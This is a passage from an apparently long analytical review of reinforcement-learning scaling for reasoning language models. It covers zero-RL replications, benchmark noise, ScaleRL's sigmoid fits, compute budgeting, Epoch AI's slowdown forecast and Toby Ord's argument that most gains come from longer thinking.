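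*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) reported a larger run than R1-Zero. It applied zero-RL to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. The group, from Renmin University, Ant Group and Tsinghua University, ran its experiments on 320 H200 GPUs. Much of the setup followed DeepSeek's, including 16 attempts per question, equally weighted accuracy and format rewards, and a reference model replaced every 400 steps. The main differences were the policy-gradient method and a limit on answer length that started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000.

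After this first stage, which involved no SFT, the trillion-parameter model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%, and 84.2% on AIME 2026. A 104-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained with the same method, scored 71.2% and 65.3%. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more from zero-RL, particularly on harder tests. Their scores support the claim about size better than the claim about harder tests. The larger model led by 16 to 22 points on six competition benchmarks, but its smallest lead was on the exam where both models scored lowest.

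The comparison doesn't show how much of that lead came from RL either. Tang and colleagues' main results don't include scores for the two base models before training, and the larger one may already have been well ahead.

Tang and colleagues then fine-tuned the original base model on shortened versions of the trained model's correct answers and ran more RL. The AIME 2026 score rose to 88.1% after the fine-tuning and to 92.5% after the second RL stage. The fine-tuning meant that the model was no longer strictly zero-RL, although the solutions it imitated came from its own earlier training.

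### Models that began further along

Some of the best-known results from the same period support a narrower claim, because the models had already been through SFT. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, at almost the same time as R1. It fine-tuned the model on ordinary examples and then on a small set of long chains of thought before starting RL. The model reached 77.5% on AIME 2024 without a value model, process rewards or tree search.

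Kimi k1.5 is good evidence that a second company, Moonshot, independently found outcome rewards and long answers to be enough, but it can't show that supervised fine-tuning was unnecessary. Moonshot kept the model's weights private, so outsiders could check less of its work than of DeepSeek's.

Mistral AI's Magistral, from June 2025, is closer to R1-Zero. Mistral trained Magistral Medium with RL alone, using no reasoning examples from another model, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. But the starting model, Mistral Medium 3, could already follow instructions and call tools, so the run did not begin from a base model. Mistral trained a smaller version, Magistral Small, on answers from Magistral Medium before applying RL.

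DeepScaleR is a less direct replication of R1-Zero because its developers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. They then applied RL on 40,000 mathematics problems. The gains therefore show only that RL can improve a model that has already been distilled.

### Microsoft's run without distillation

Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026, after trying harder than most developers to keep other models' reasoning out of the training. Microsoft AI's paper *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a base model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. The company used no text from language models in pretraining and tried to remove any it found in its sources. A further training stage emphasized science, mathematics and code, but the model had seen no reasoning traces when RL began.

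This makes the run one of the best tests of Tunstall's argument. The critics had argued that R1-Zero worked because its base model had picked up reasoning from OpenAI's outputs on the web. Microsoft's filter can't have caught every page with those outputs, but its model should have seen far fewer of them, and RL still worked.

For the science and mathematics part of the training, Microsoft began with DeepSeek's prompt template and a modified GRPO. It assembled over 5 million questions, with more than 550,000 in the hardest set. The system first sampled 16 attempts at a question and continued to 128 only if between 5% and 80% of them succeeded. It then dropped any question with a final success rate below 10% or above 80%. Microsoft raised the limit on answer length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

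As the answers grew longer, foreign words began to appear in the model's chains of thought, as they had in R1-Zero's, even though the model's training data was mostly English. Microsoft found that these words coincided with growing instability and added a reward for staying in one language, as DeepSeek had done with R1.

The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 94.5% on AIME 2026. Microsoft describes the gains during RL as log-linear over many thousands of steps, much like the steady rise on OpenAI's logarithmic charts for o1.

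The published curve, however, joins several runs with different base models, length limits and software. When training collapsed, or when a better base model became available, Microsoft fine-tuned a fresh base model on successful answers from the earlier RL and continued RL from there. About a million of these answers were enough to recover the previous performance. The curve shows that a company could keep improving a model this way for a long time, but it doesn't show how one fixed recipe responds to more RL compute.

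The final scores also reflect later stages of training. Microsoft trained separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for programming with tools, and for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them by SFT on their outputs and ran a final round of RL. The 97.0% is therefore evidence for the whole process. Only the first part of the science and mathematics training was zero-RL like R1-Zero's.

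### How much of the reported gain is noise

Many of these comparisons use only 30 problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) re-tested published models under one standard setup. Scores on small mathematics benchmarks varied with the random seed, sampling settings, prompt wording and hardware. Under the standard setup, many of the gains attributed to RL were no larger than the noise, and some of the RL-trained models had overfitted to AIME 2024. Models trained by SFT on reasoning examples generalized better to other tests.

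If a model has an even chance of solving each of the 30 AIME problems, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points, so two runs of the same model could easily differ by 10 points. Averaging over 16 runs reduces the standard deviation to 2.3 points, 32 runs to 1.6 and 64 runs to 1.1. These figures are upper limits, because a problem that the model always solves or always fails adds no variation.

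Hu and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem, so their lead of about one point over DeepSeek means very little. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts, and the gains of one and two points they report from equal weighting and looser clipping could be due to chance. The gains of six and eight points in the same table are harder to attribute to chance.

Repeated testing also can't remove the variation between training runs. Yu and colleagues warn that small differences in data or settings can greatly change the outcome, but their table gives a single score for each version. They also judged their changes on the same 30 problems they used to report the final result, so part of the improvement may be specific to that exam. The rise from 30% to 50% is probably real, but the table doesn't reliably show how much each change would contribute elsewhere.

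None of this undermines the basic finding. Yu and colleagues' model started near 0% on AIME and reached 50%, and the Ring model did nearly as well on the 2025 and 2026 exams as on the 2024 one. Noise of a few points matters when a paper ranks one recipe above another or claims a small improvement on a model that could already reason.

### Which parts of the recipe mattered

PPO produced about the same result as GRPO from the same base model, so GRPO was not essential. Tang and colleagues compared four algorithms on their 104-billion-parameter model, and three of them showed a trade-off between speed of improvement and stability. CISPO, which keeps learning from tokens that ordinary clipping would ignore, improved fastest and was the least stable. GRPO improved slowest and was the most stable, and DAPO fell between them on both measures. The fourth, GSPO, kept the model's output varied but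 did little to lengthen its answers, which made it a poor choice for the start of training.

Yu and colleagues applied the method using only mathematics, instead of DeepSeek's mixture of subjects, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports gains on models much smaller than DeepSeek's, which has 671 billion parameters. The size of the base model still seems to affect how much it can improve with this training.

The format reward was also unnecessary. Hu and colleagues found that, with a suitable prompt, their base model usually used the right tags from the start and soon learned to do so reliably, because answers outside the tags earned nothing. The choice of format reward can still matter. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, one version let answers grow without limit without improving accuracy, while another taught the model to stop properly.

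The evidence conflicts on whether training needs the drift penalty. Yu and colleagues removed it because they wanted the model to move far from its starting point, and Hu and colleagues and Microsoft also trained without it. When Tang and colleagues removed it from their first stage, the reward eventually crashed. The difference may come from the rest of the setup, since Hu and colleagues updated the model once per batch of fresh attempts, while Tang and colleagues reused each batch for several updates and deliberately amplified unlikely tokens. Tang and colleagues did drop the penalty in their second stage, after fine-tuning had given them a more stable starting point. The penalty seems to be one of several ways to keep training stable.

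Long runs needed some form of stabilization, partly because of a software problem. Developers usually generate attempts with one program and calculate updates with another. Small rounding differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and these errors can build up. Without a correction, Tang and colleagues' test run collapsed within about 800 steps. An existing fix delayed the collapse until about step 2,700, and only their own correction kept the run stable throughout. Microsoft traced its early collapses to the same kind of mismatch.

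Hu and colleagues, Tang and colleagues and Microsoft all saw answers lengthen as accuracy improved. But when Tang and colleagues compared answer limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, the higher limit produced much longer answers and only a marginally higher reward.

All the successful runs had a reliable check on the final answer, though it did not have to be a fixed rule. When their questions became too hard for simple matching, Tang and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with the reference. The runs also needed questions that the model could sometimes solve. DeepSeek used a broad set of questions, while later groups discarded those that were too easy or too hard. This filtering raised Yu and colleagues' score by eight points.

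These conclusions come mostly from tests on models smaller than R1-Zero, and from groups that changed several things at once. Also, a setting that speeds up the first thousand training steps may not change the model's final score. ScaleRL, a later comparison of recipes, set out to measure these two effects separately.

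## How scores grow as reinforcement-learning compute grows

To predict which of two RL recipes would score higher with ten times the compute, researchers have to run each one for a long time, record its score along the way and describe the shape of the curve, because final scores alone don't show this. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues did this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025), working mostly at Meta and using more than 400,000 GPU hours of experiments. They also combined the existing methods that did best into a recipe called ScaleRL.

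Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of long reasoning, then trained it with RL on about 52,000 mathematics questions. After every 100 updates, they tested the model on 1,000 held-out questions from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. The share of correct answers (the pass rate) gave one point on the curve.

### Ceiling, midpoint and steepness

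Khatri and colleagues fitted the points with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]

C is the RL compute in GPU hours, R(C) is the pass rate after that much training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. The other three numbers come from the fit. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, because the term in brackets is 2 when C equals C_mid. B is the steepness, and a higher value means the improvement happens over a narrower range of compute.

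The longest run had a fitted ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU hours and a steepness of 1.70. At 50,000 hours, C_mid / C is 0.218, and 0.218 to the power 1.70 is 0.075. By then the model had made 1/1.075, or 93%, of its total gain. The same calculation for other budgets gives the value of each doubling:

| GPU hours | Share of total gain reached | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
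| 3,125 | 10.7% | |
| 6,250 | 28.0% | 17.3 |
| 12,500 | 55.8% | 27.8 |
| 25,000 | 80.4% | 24.6 |
| 50,000 | 93.0% | 12.6 |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 4.7 |
| 200,000 (not run) | 99.3% | 1.6 |

Doubling the compute raises the score most around the midpoint. Going from 6,250 to 12,500 hours of computing brought more than a quarter of the total gain. The last doubling of the run took another 50,000 hours and brought less than a twentieth, so each unit of improvement took about 47 times as much compute. That doubling raised the pass rate by at most 3 percentage points, because the total gain can't be more than 64.5 points.

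### Predicting the second half of a run

Khatri and colleagues used the run to 100,000 GPU hours to test whether the curve could predict later scores. They fitted it to the points between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, extended it, and kept training. The later points followed the extended curve, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. The researchers repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 17 billion active parameters, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 hours and training to 45,000. The later points again followed the curve.

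These tests were easier than they sound because the models had already made most of their gains when the forecasts began. According to their fitted curves, the smaller model had made 93% of its gain and Scout had made 90%. The forecasts still had to predict the level at which scores would plateau.

Predicting the plateau accurately still required fitting a suitable curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual form in pretraining, to the same 50,000 hours, they got a plateau of 100%. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered that estimate to 74%, while the sigmoid gave 64.5% either way. Neither long run tested whether the plateau can be predicted while the score is still climbing steeply, which is when a developer would most like to know it.

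The curves also show scores only on validation questions from the same collection as the training questions, and gains on these don't always carry over to other kinds of question. In runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stagnated while the validation score rose. In the longest run, though, accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose with compute.

More compute also meant more passes over the same questions. If the longest run made 16 attempts at each question, as the smaller ones did, its 7,400 updates used about 947,000 questions, or around 18 passes through the set of 52,000. ScaleRL also permanently drops any question that the model gets right at least 90% of the time. Part of the plateau may therefore come from the model having already learned most of what it can from these questions.

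Finally, the model had learned to reason at length by imitation before RL began, so the study adds little to the evidence for zero-RL.

### Recipes with different ceilings

Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to a recipe raise the ceiling, while others help the model approach the same ceiling sooner. Computing the model's output layer in 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. This fix reduces the software mismatch that had caused collapses in the Ring and Microsoft runs. CISPO and GSPO also had much higher ceilings than DAPO's training objective. By contrast, sending each update to the generating GPUs immediately, instead of alternating between generation and training, mainly saved time.

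In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Khatri and colleagues warn that training for longer cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling. Early results can also be misleading, because some changes slow a run down at first and raise its ceiling. The fits for several versions of ScaleRL show this:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU hours) | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
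| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |
| Mathematics and code, score on code | 1,675 | 1.09 | 61.5% |

Three repeats of the standard run suggested that the ceiling has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the gains from longer answers and larger batches are probably real. Both changes moved the midpoint from about 2,500 hours to about 11,000. Anyone who compared these runs after 3,000 hours would have chosen the wrong one. Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute that the smaller model used.

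A ceiling therefore applies to a particular combination of model, questions, length limit and algorithm, not to RL in general. The contribution of each component is also hard to isolate. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished ScaleRL recipe, nearly all the versions reached about the same ceiling, even without the 32-bit fix or with DAPO's objective. A component that greatly improves a weak recipe may add little to a strong one. The researchers still kept such components because training was faster or more stable with them.

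ScaleRL also beat recipes modelled on those of DeepSeek, DAPO, Mistral and the Chinese company MiniMax. The comparison with DeepSeek isn't quite fair, because the imitation used a clipping limit of 0.2, whereas DeepSeek had disclosed a value of 10 for R1's first RL stage. In DAPO's objective, which is closely related to GRPO, changing the upper clipping limit changed the score at which the curve levelled off. The DeepSeek imitation also became unstable after about 6,000 hours, as too many answers reached the length limit, so the curve fitted to its scores is a poor guide to where they would have levelled off.

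### Larger models and repeated questions

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked at the effect of model size. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 50,000 mathematics questions. Some started as base models and others as instruction-tuned ones. Instead of the pass rate, they tracked L, the share of 500 held-out questions that a model got wrong:

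log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the level of the line, and k(N) is the learning efficiency. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by the same factor, 10^−k. If k is 0.1, the factor is 0.79, so a model that gets half the questions wrong would get 40% wrong with ten times the compute and 32% wrong with a hundred times. Halving the error rate would take about a thousand times the compute.

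Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage shrank with size. Tan and colleagues model learning efficiency as k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N), which reaches half of its maximum at N₀ parameters and then rises more and more slowly. Beyond 32 billion parameters, the extra efficiency was small. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one at equal compute because it could complete more updates. The curve they fitted to the smaller models closely predicted the largest one's results, and ScaleRL did not attempt this kind of forecast.

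This power law has no ceiling below 100%, whereas ScaleRL's runs levelled off between 60% and 71%. A power law can fit the middle of a run and still miss the plateau, as happened with ScaleRL's longest run, so this one's good fit doesn't show what would happen with more compute. The instruction-tuned models also wrote answers of only about 700 to 1,400 tokens, so the study covers much shorter reasoning than R1-Zero's.

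Tan and colleagues found that training repeatedly on a small set of questions worked nearly as well as training on a larger one, and that final performance depended mostly on the number of updates. This finding makes ScaleRL's repeated passes over its questions less of a concern, at least for sets as large as its 52,000.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Two runs with equal compute can spend it very differently. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure RL compute by the total number of attempts:

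C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of questions per update, n is the number of attempts at each question, and M is the number of updates. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts came from 10,400 updates, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. The researchers varied n from 8 to 2,048 and tested the main result on three instruction-tuned models, in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU hours.

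As the compute budget grew, the best number of attempts per question rose and then leveled off. With more attempts per question, scores improved more slowly but kept improving for longer. On questions that the model initially got right 30% to 60% of the time, 512 attempts worked best at the largest budgets, and 2,048 did no better.

The best number of attempts per question was lower on hard questions, where the initial success rate was at most about 6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that extra attempts at questions the model never solves are wasted, so the compute is better used for more updates on questions it can solve. Extra attempts mostly made the model more consistent on the easier questions, and they helped it find its first correct solutions on the hard ones.

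In this study, repeating questions eventually hurt performance. With 6,000 of the easier questions, performance improved up to 512 attempts per question. With only 500 questions, it peaked at 256 attempts, and further training led to overfitting. Khatri's team had found that the number of attempts per question made little difference, but they compared only 8 to 32 attempts and held the total batch size constant.

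Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, separate the compute used to generate attempts from the compute used to update the model and run a reward model. In their runs on a 3-billion-parameter model, the split with the highest training reward used about 72% of the compute for updates when fixed rules supplied the reward, and about 44% with a process reward model, which uses some of the budget for grading. The experiments were small, with two attempts per question, and the best runs' average accuracies on 500 test questions differed by less than two points, which is too little to rank them. Still, a single figure for total compute leaves out much of what a developer would need to reproduce a result.

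### A wider range of compute in games

Game-playing agents take little enough compute to train that researchers can test scaling laws over a wide range of budgets. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small neural networks, not language models, to play Starpilot and Craftax. Average game scores were hard to predict, so they compared the agents with one another using Elo, the rating system used in chess. The best rating at each compute budget rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute.

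The researchers fitted these lines to runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations and then trained larger agents. With ten times as much compute, the agents scored 41 points below the prediction in Starpilot and 45 points above it in Craftax. With a hundred times as much, they scored about 80 points below it in both games, roughly a third of what a tenfold increase should have added. Those shortfalls might be the beginning of a plateau, but two results aren't enough to establish that.

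The overall trend in Craftax also hid a reversal. A larger network led at one budget, fell behind a smaller one at three times that budget, and led again later. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped fighting once they learned to reach a dungeon. If they replaced one skill with another, they didn't need the larger network's extra capacity, and the smaller network could practise more for the same compute. The researchers doubt that a single scaling law applies to every RL task.

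### Why a straight line and a sigmoid fit the same points

In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy rose steadily with compute plotted on a logarithmic axis, while ScaleRL's curve is a sigmoid. The same run can fit both descriptions because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight. In the table for ScaleRL's longest run, the two doublings of compute nearest the midpoint added 27.8% and 24.6% of the total gain. On a straight line, each would have added about 26%, and normal variation between tests could easily hide the difference.

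Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derive the line as a local approximation of the sigmoid. If f is the share of the total gain that a model has made so far, the slope of the sigmoid against the natural logarithm of compute is

(A − R₀) · B · f · (1 − f)

A sigmoid with a low ceiling and a high steepness can have the same slope at a given point as one with a high ceiling and a low steepness. Suppose a model started at 30%, has reached 45%, and is gaining about 10 points per doubling of compute. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 60% and a steepness of 2 and one with a ceiling of 90% and a steepness of 1.33 both fit these numbers.

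| Compute relative to now | Straight line | Sigmoid, ceiling 60% | Sigmoid, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 36% | 37% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 55% | 54% | 57% |
| 4 | 66% | 58% | 71% |
| 16 | 87% | 60% | 86% |
| 64 | 107% | 60% | 89% |

Between half and twice the current compute, the three predictions stay within three points of each other. At 16 times, the lowest and highest are 27 points apart. The line eventually passes 100%, so it must fail at some point, but until then it can be more accurate than a sigmoid with the wrong ceiling.

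Shen and colleagues used RL to train chess-playing language models of up to 1 billion parameters. Most of their runs stopped before the scores levelled off, so they reported slopes and did not try to estimate ceilings for most models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley extended two runs to almost twice the compute they had used for fitting. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, while the one with added programming questions flattened as the sigmoid predicted.

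A developer can therefore use either shape to predict scores for a short extension of a run. But estimating the ceiling requires scores that have already begun to flatten. If they are still rising steadily on a logarithmic chart, the developer can't tell how much improvement is left.

### What developers have reported

Companies that train commercial models publish much weaker evidence than these controlled studies. When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute, with o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI infers that it was RL compute, because an early version of o1 scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the axis had included pretraining, a model with so little compute would probably have scored much lower.

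The finished o1 had about a thousand times the compute of that early version, and OpenAI had reported that it scored 74% with one attempt per problem. If the chart used similar test settings, accuracy rose by about 49 points over three tenfold increases in compute, or about 16 points each. At that rate, it would reach 100% with roughly 40 times o1's compute. A plateau on AIME soon after o3 would therefore reflect the exam's maximum score and be little evidence about the limits of RL.

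Khatri and colleagues cite a similar increase in RL compute between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Both reports give the ratio between two amounts of compute but neither amount. They also compare finished products, which can differ in data, algorithms and base models, so outsiders can't attribute the improvement to compute alone.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), the announcement of a new reasoning model, comes closer to a scaling curve. It plots accuracy on training questions against the number of RL steps, and both pass@1 and pass@16 rise steadily on a logarithmic scale. A second plot shows smooth improvement on held-out questions, which is more informative because a model can raise its score on training questions by memorizing answers.

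Meta calls the gains predictable but does not present a forecast made before the run. Equal numbers of steps also probably used very different amounts of compute, so scores that follow a straight line when plotted against steps may not do so when plotted against compute. Meta's reward penalized long thinking, and on tests such as AIME the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to use far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again.

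Microsoft's log-linear curve for MAI-Thinking-1 has a different weakness, since it joins several runs. The companies all report that long RL runs kept improving their models. Their reports are much less useful for estimating how much compute another point of accuracy takes, or whether the next tenfold increase in compute would improve scores as much as the last.

### RL's share of training compute

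Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL compute at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, measured in GPU hours. In a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. R1-Zero's RL run cost about $202,000, which is within that range.

Epoch AI had published a much higher estimate for R1, of about 20% of the operations used in pretraining. Epoch assumed that DeepSeek's model generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL, which the training details DeepSeek later released make implausible. Even if each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had run to the maximum length, the total would have been about 211 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of what Epoch assumed. R1's own RL took less than half as many GPU hours as R1-Zero's, so including it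 would still leave the total far below 2 trillion.

If RL and pretraining took the same number of operations per token, R1-Zero's RL would have taken at most about 2% as many operations as its pretraining. The share in GPU hours is higher, probably because generating text one token at a time uses the hardware less efficiently.

Some other early reasoning models used an even smaller share. Epoch AI estimates less than 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose RL stage took 140,000 GPU hours, and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But both models also benefited from RL that other companies had done, because Nvidia had first fine-tuned its model on R1's outputs and Microsoft had used outputs from OpenAI's o3-mini. The low figures therefore don't show that strong reasoning needs almost no RL.

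The reports on o3, Grok 4 and Muse Spark don't include RL compute as a share of pretraining compute. If o1's share was about the same as R1-Zero's, a tenfold increase in RL compute on a similar base model would have brought o3's to nearly 40%. But OpenAI has not disclosed o1's share, which could have been much larger or smaller.

The best share of compute to use for RL may grow with the total budget. Shen and colleagues used their chess results to calculate how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. When the budget was small, the best split gave nearly all of it to pretraining, because RL achieved little with a weak starting model. As budgets and models grew, the calculated share for RL rose from about 20% with 50 million parameters to 28% with 680 million. If large language models behave similarly, DeepSeek could have put much more compute into RL to good effect.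 This extrapolates a long way from small chess models, though a test with a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model found the same link between pretraining and later gains from RL.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the rapid growth in RL compute would soon end. It said OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which were released four months apart. Total compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Since RL is part of that total, once it made up a large share, it could grow only about as fast as the total. Epoch AI thought RL compute growth might slow to that rate within a year, and that progress in reasoning models might slow too.

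The overestimate of R1's reinforcement-learning compute affects the projected date of catching up with the frontier more than it affects the argument. If that compute started at Epoch AI's figure of 6 × 10²³ operations and grew tenfold every four months, it would catch up in about 11 months, assuming the frontier started at 10²⁶ operations and grew fourfold a year. Starting from a tenth of Epoch AI's figure, it would take about 16 months.

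Some slowdown was almost unavoidable. If RL compute had kept growing tenfold every four months from January 2025 to December 2026, it would have increased by a factor of more than 500,000. Even from the lower starting point, RL compute would now be about 24 times that of the largest runs in Epoch AI's projection.

The developers' reports don't show when growth slowed. Grok 4's leap came in 2025, while Epoch AI still expected rapid growth. In August 2026, Meta announced that it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2. The passage, which appears in Willison's (2026) blog post *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, gives no figure and doesn't specify RL.

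Epoch AI also warned that developers might run out of suitable questions. Microsoft has since assembled more than 5 million questions to train MAI-Thinking-1 in science and mathematics, and Tan's results suggest that a large set can be reused. Questions may still run short in subjects where answers are hard to check.

The 2026 systems that Brown described work for far longer than o3 did, so the possible slowdown in progress has not appeared in the models' abilities. This doesn't show that RL compute kept growing at its early pace, because Epoch AI had said that better data and algorithms might sustain progress after compute growth slowed. ScaleRL reports that one such change, a switch to 32-bit precision, raised one recipe's fitted ceiling by nine points, at least three times what the final 50,000 GPU hours of the longest run could have added.

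## How much of the gain comes from thinking longer

RL lengthens a model's answers as it raises its scores, so part of any gain may come from longer thinking. Longer answers cost the developer more every time someone uses the model, whereas training is a one-time cost. To separate the effect of longer thinking from that of better reasoning, researchers can compare models at the same number of tokens. They can also vary how long one model thinks by cutting its chain of thought short, making it continue, or using extra tokens for more attempts.

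### One long attempt or many short ones

Guo and colleagues gave R1 and GPT-4o 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% with a single attempt and used 8,793 thinking tokens on average. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. To offset the difference in tokens, they also took a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o attempts at each problem. The 16 attempts used about 11,400 tokens in total, more than R1 used, but the vote barely improved GPT-4o's score.

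Extra tokens therefore don't help much unless the model can use them well. The comparison doesn't show how much of that ability came from RL, since R1 and GPT-4o also differ in their base models and the rest of their training.

In a long chain of thought, the model can find a mistake and continue from the corrected step, whereas separate attempts can't build on one another. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checking, an attempt has a 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, chance of success. If the model checks its work and fixes 80% of its mistakes, each step is right 98% of the time, and the chance of success rises to 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. If checking doubles the length, the same number of tokens would allow two unchecked attempts, with only a 3% chance that at least one is right.

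This example assumes that the model can recognize its own mistakes, but studies of R1-Zero and similar models found only weak evidence for that. Long chains of thought may also help in simpler ways, such as by dividing a calculation into smaller steps.

R1 wrote more on harder problems, from under 7,000 tokens on simple ones to over 18,000 on the hardest. It could still follow a wrong approach to the end, so repeated attempts also helped. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8% with one attempt. With 64 attempts, the majority vote was right on 26 of the 30 problems (86.7%), and at least one attempt was right on 27 (90.0%). The vote gained about seven points over a single attempt but used 64 times as many tokens.

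### Ord's case that most of the gain is longer thinking

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), argues that RL helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer chains of thought. He compared two Anthropic models, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer one was the older one with reasoning training added. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below that line the older model's score fell at its own, much shorter length. This gap is the gain at equal length, and he attributed the rest of the improvement to longer chains, which in one case were about 30 times as long.

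| | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice problems in the style of AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares depend on counting the gain from training first. If Ord had started by giving the older model 30 times as many tokens, it might have improved very little, as GPT-4o did with voting. He would then have attributed almost the whole gain to training. Ord agrees that RL makes the longer chains useful, but argues that developers have to keep paying for those chains to get most of the benefit.

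He also compared the slopes of OpenAI's two charts for o1. A later version of the charts gives relative amounts of compute, which confirm that each chart covers a hundredfold range. The chart from o3's launch extends the RL curve to a ten-thousandfold range.

| | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking compute, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 points |
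| RL compute, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |
| RL compute, o1 and o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 points |

Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much thinking compute. Ord estimates that the same gain would take 10,000 times as much RL compute, because a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking compute does. The rounded scores in the table give a factor between about 4,300 and 7,400, which is still far more than 100.

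Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much RL compute improves accuracy about as much as letting the model think three times as long. OpenAI's charts of accuracy against tokens fit this rule, since o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score. GPT-5 reduced the tokens needed by a similar factor compared with o3, but that supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, which Ord infers from the reduction itself.

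Even at this rate, scaling RL was worthwhile at first because it used so little compute. If RL adds 1% to a model's training compute, ten times as much RL adds only 10%, and the model can then reach the same score with a third of the tokens. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggests it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected one or two more jumps from RL after GPT-5 before it became too expensive to scale further.

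His most extreme estimate is that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the increase from one early GPT generation to the next. He got this figure by combining the slopes for o1 with earlier estimates of how thinking compute trades off against training compute. One of those estimates came from board games, so the figure is much less certain than the comparison of the two slopes.

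### The replies to Ord

In the forum discussion *How well does RL scale* (2025), one commenter objected that RL also raises the score at which further thinking stops helping. The commenter asked whether Grok 4 without its RL could match the finished model by thinking 100 times as long. If it couldn't, Ord's exchange rate would apply only to tasks that the model without RL could solve with enough thinking. Ord replied that most of RL's benefit still came from enabling longer chains of thought.

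Ord also worked out in that discussion how longer answers could make the RL line look less steep. R1-Zero's answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so total compute grew with the square of the number of steps, and a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be if answers stayed the same length. Ord warned that this calculation depends on some big assumptions.

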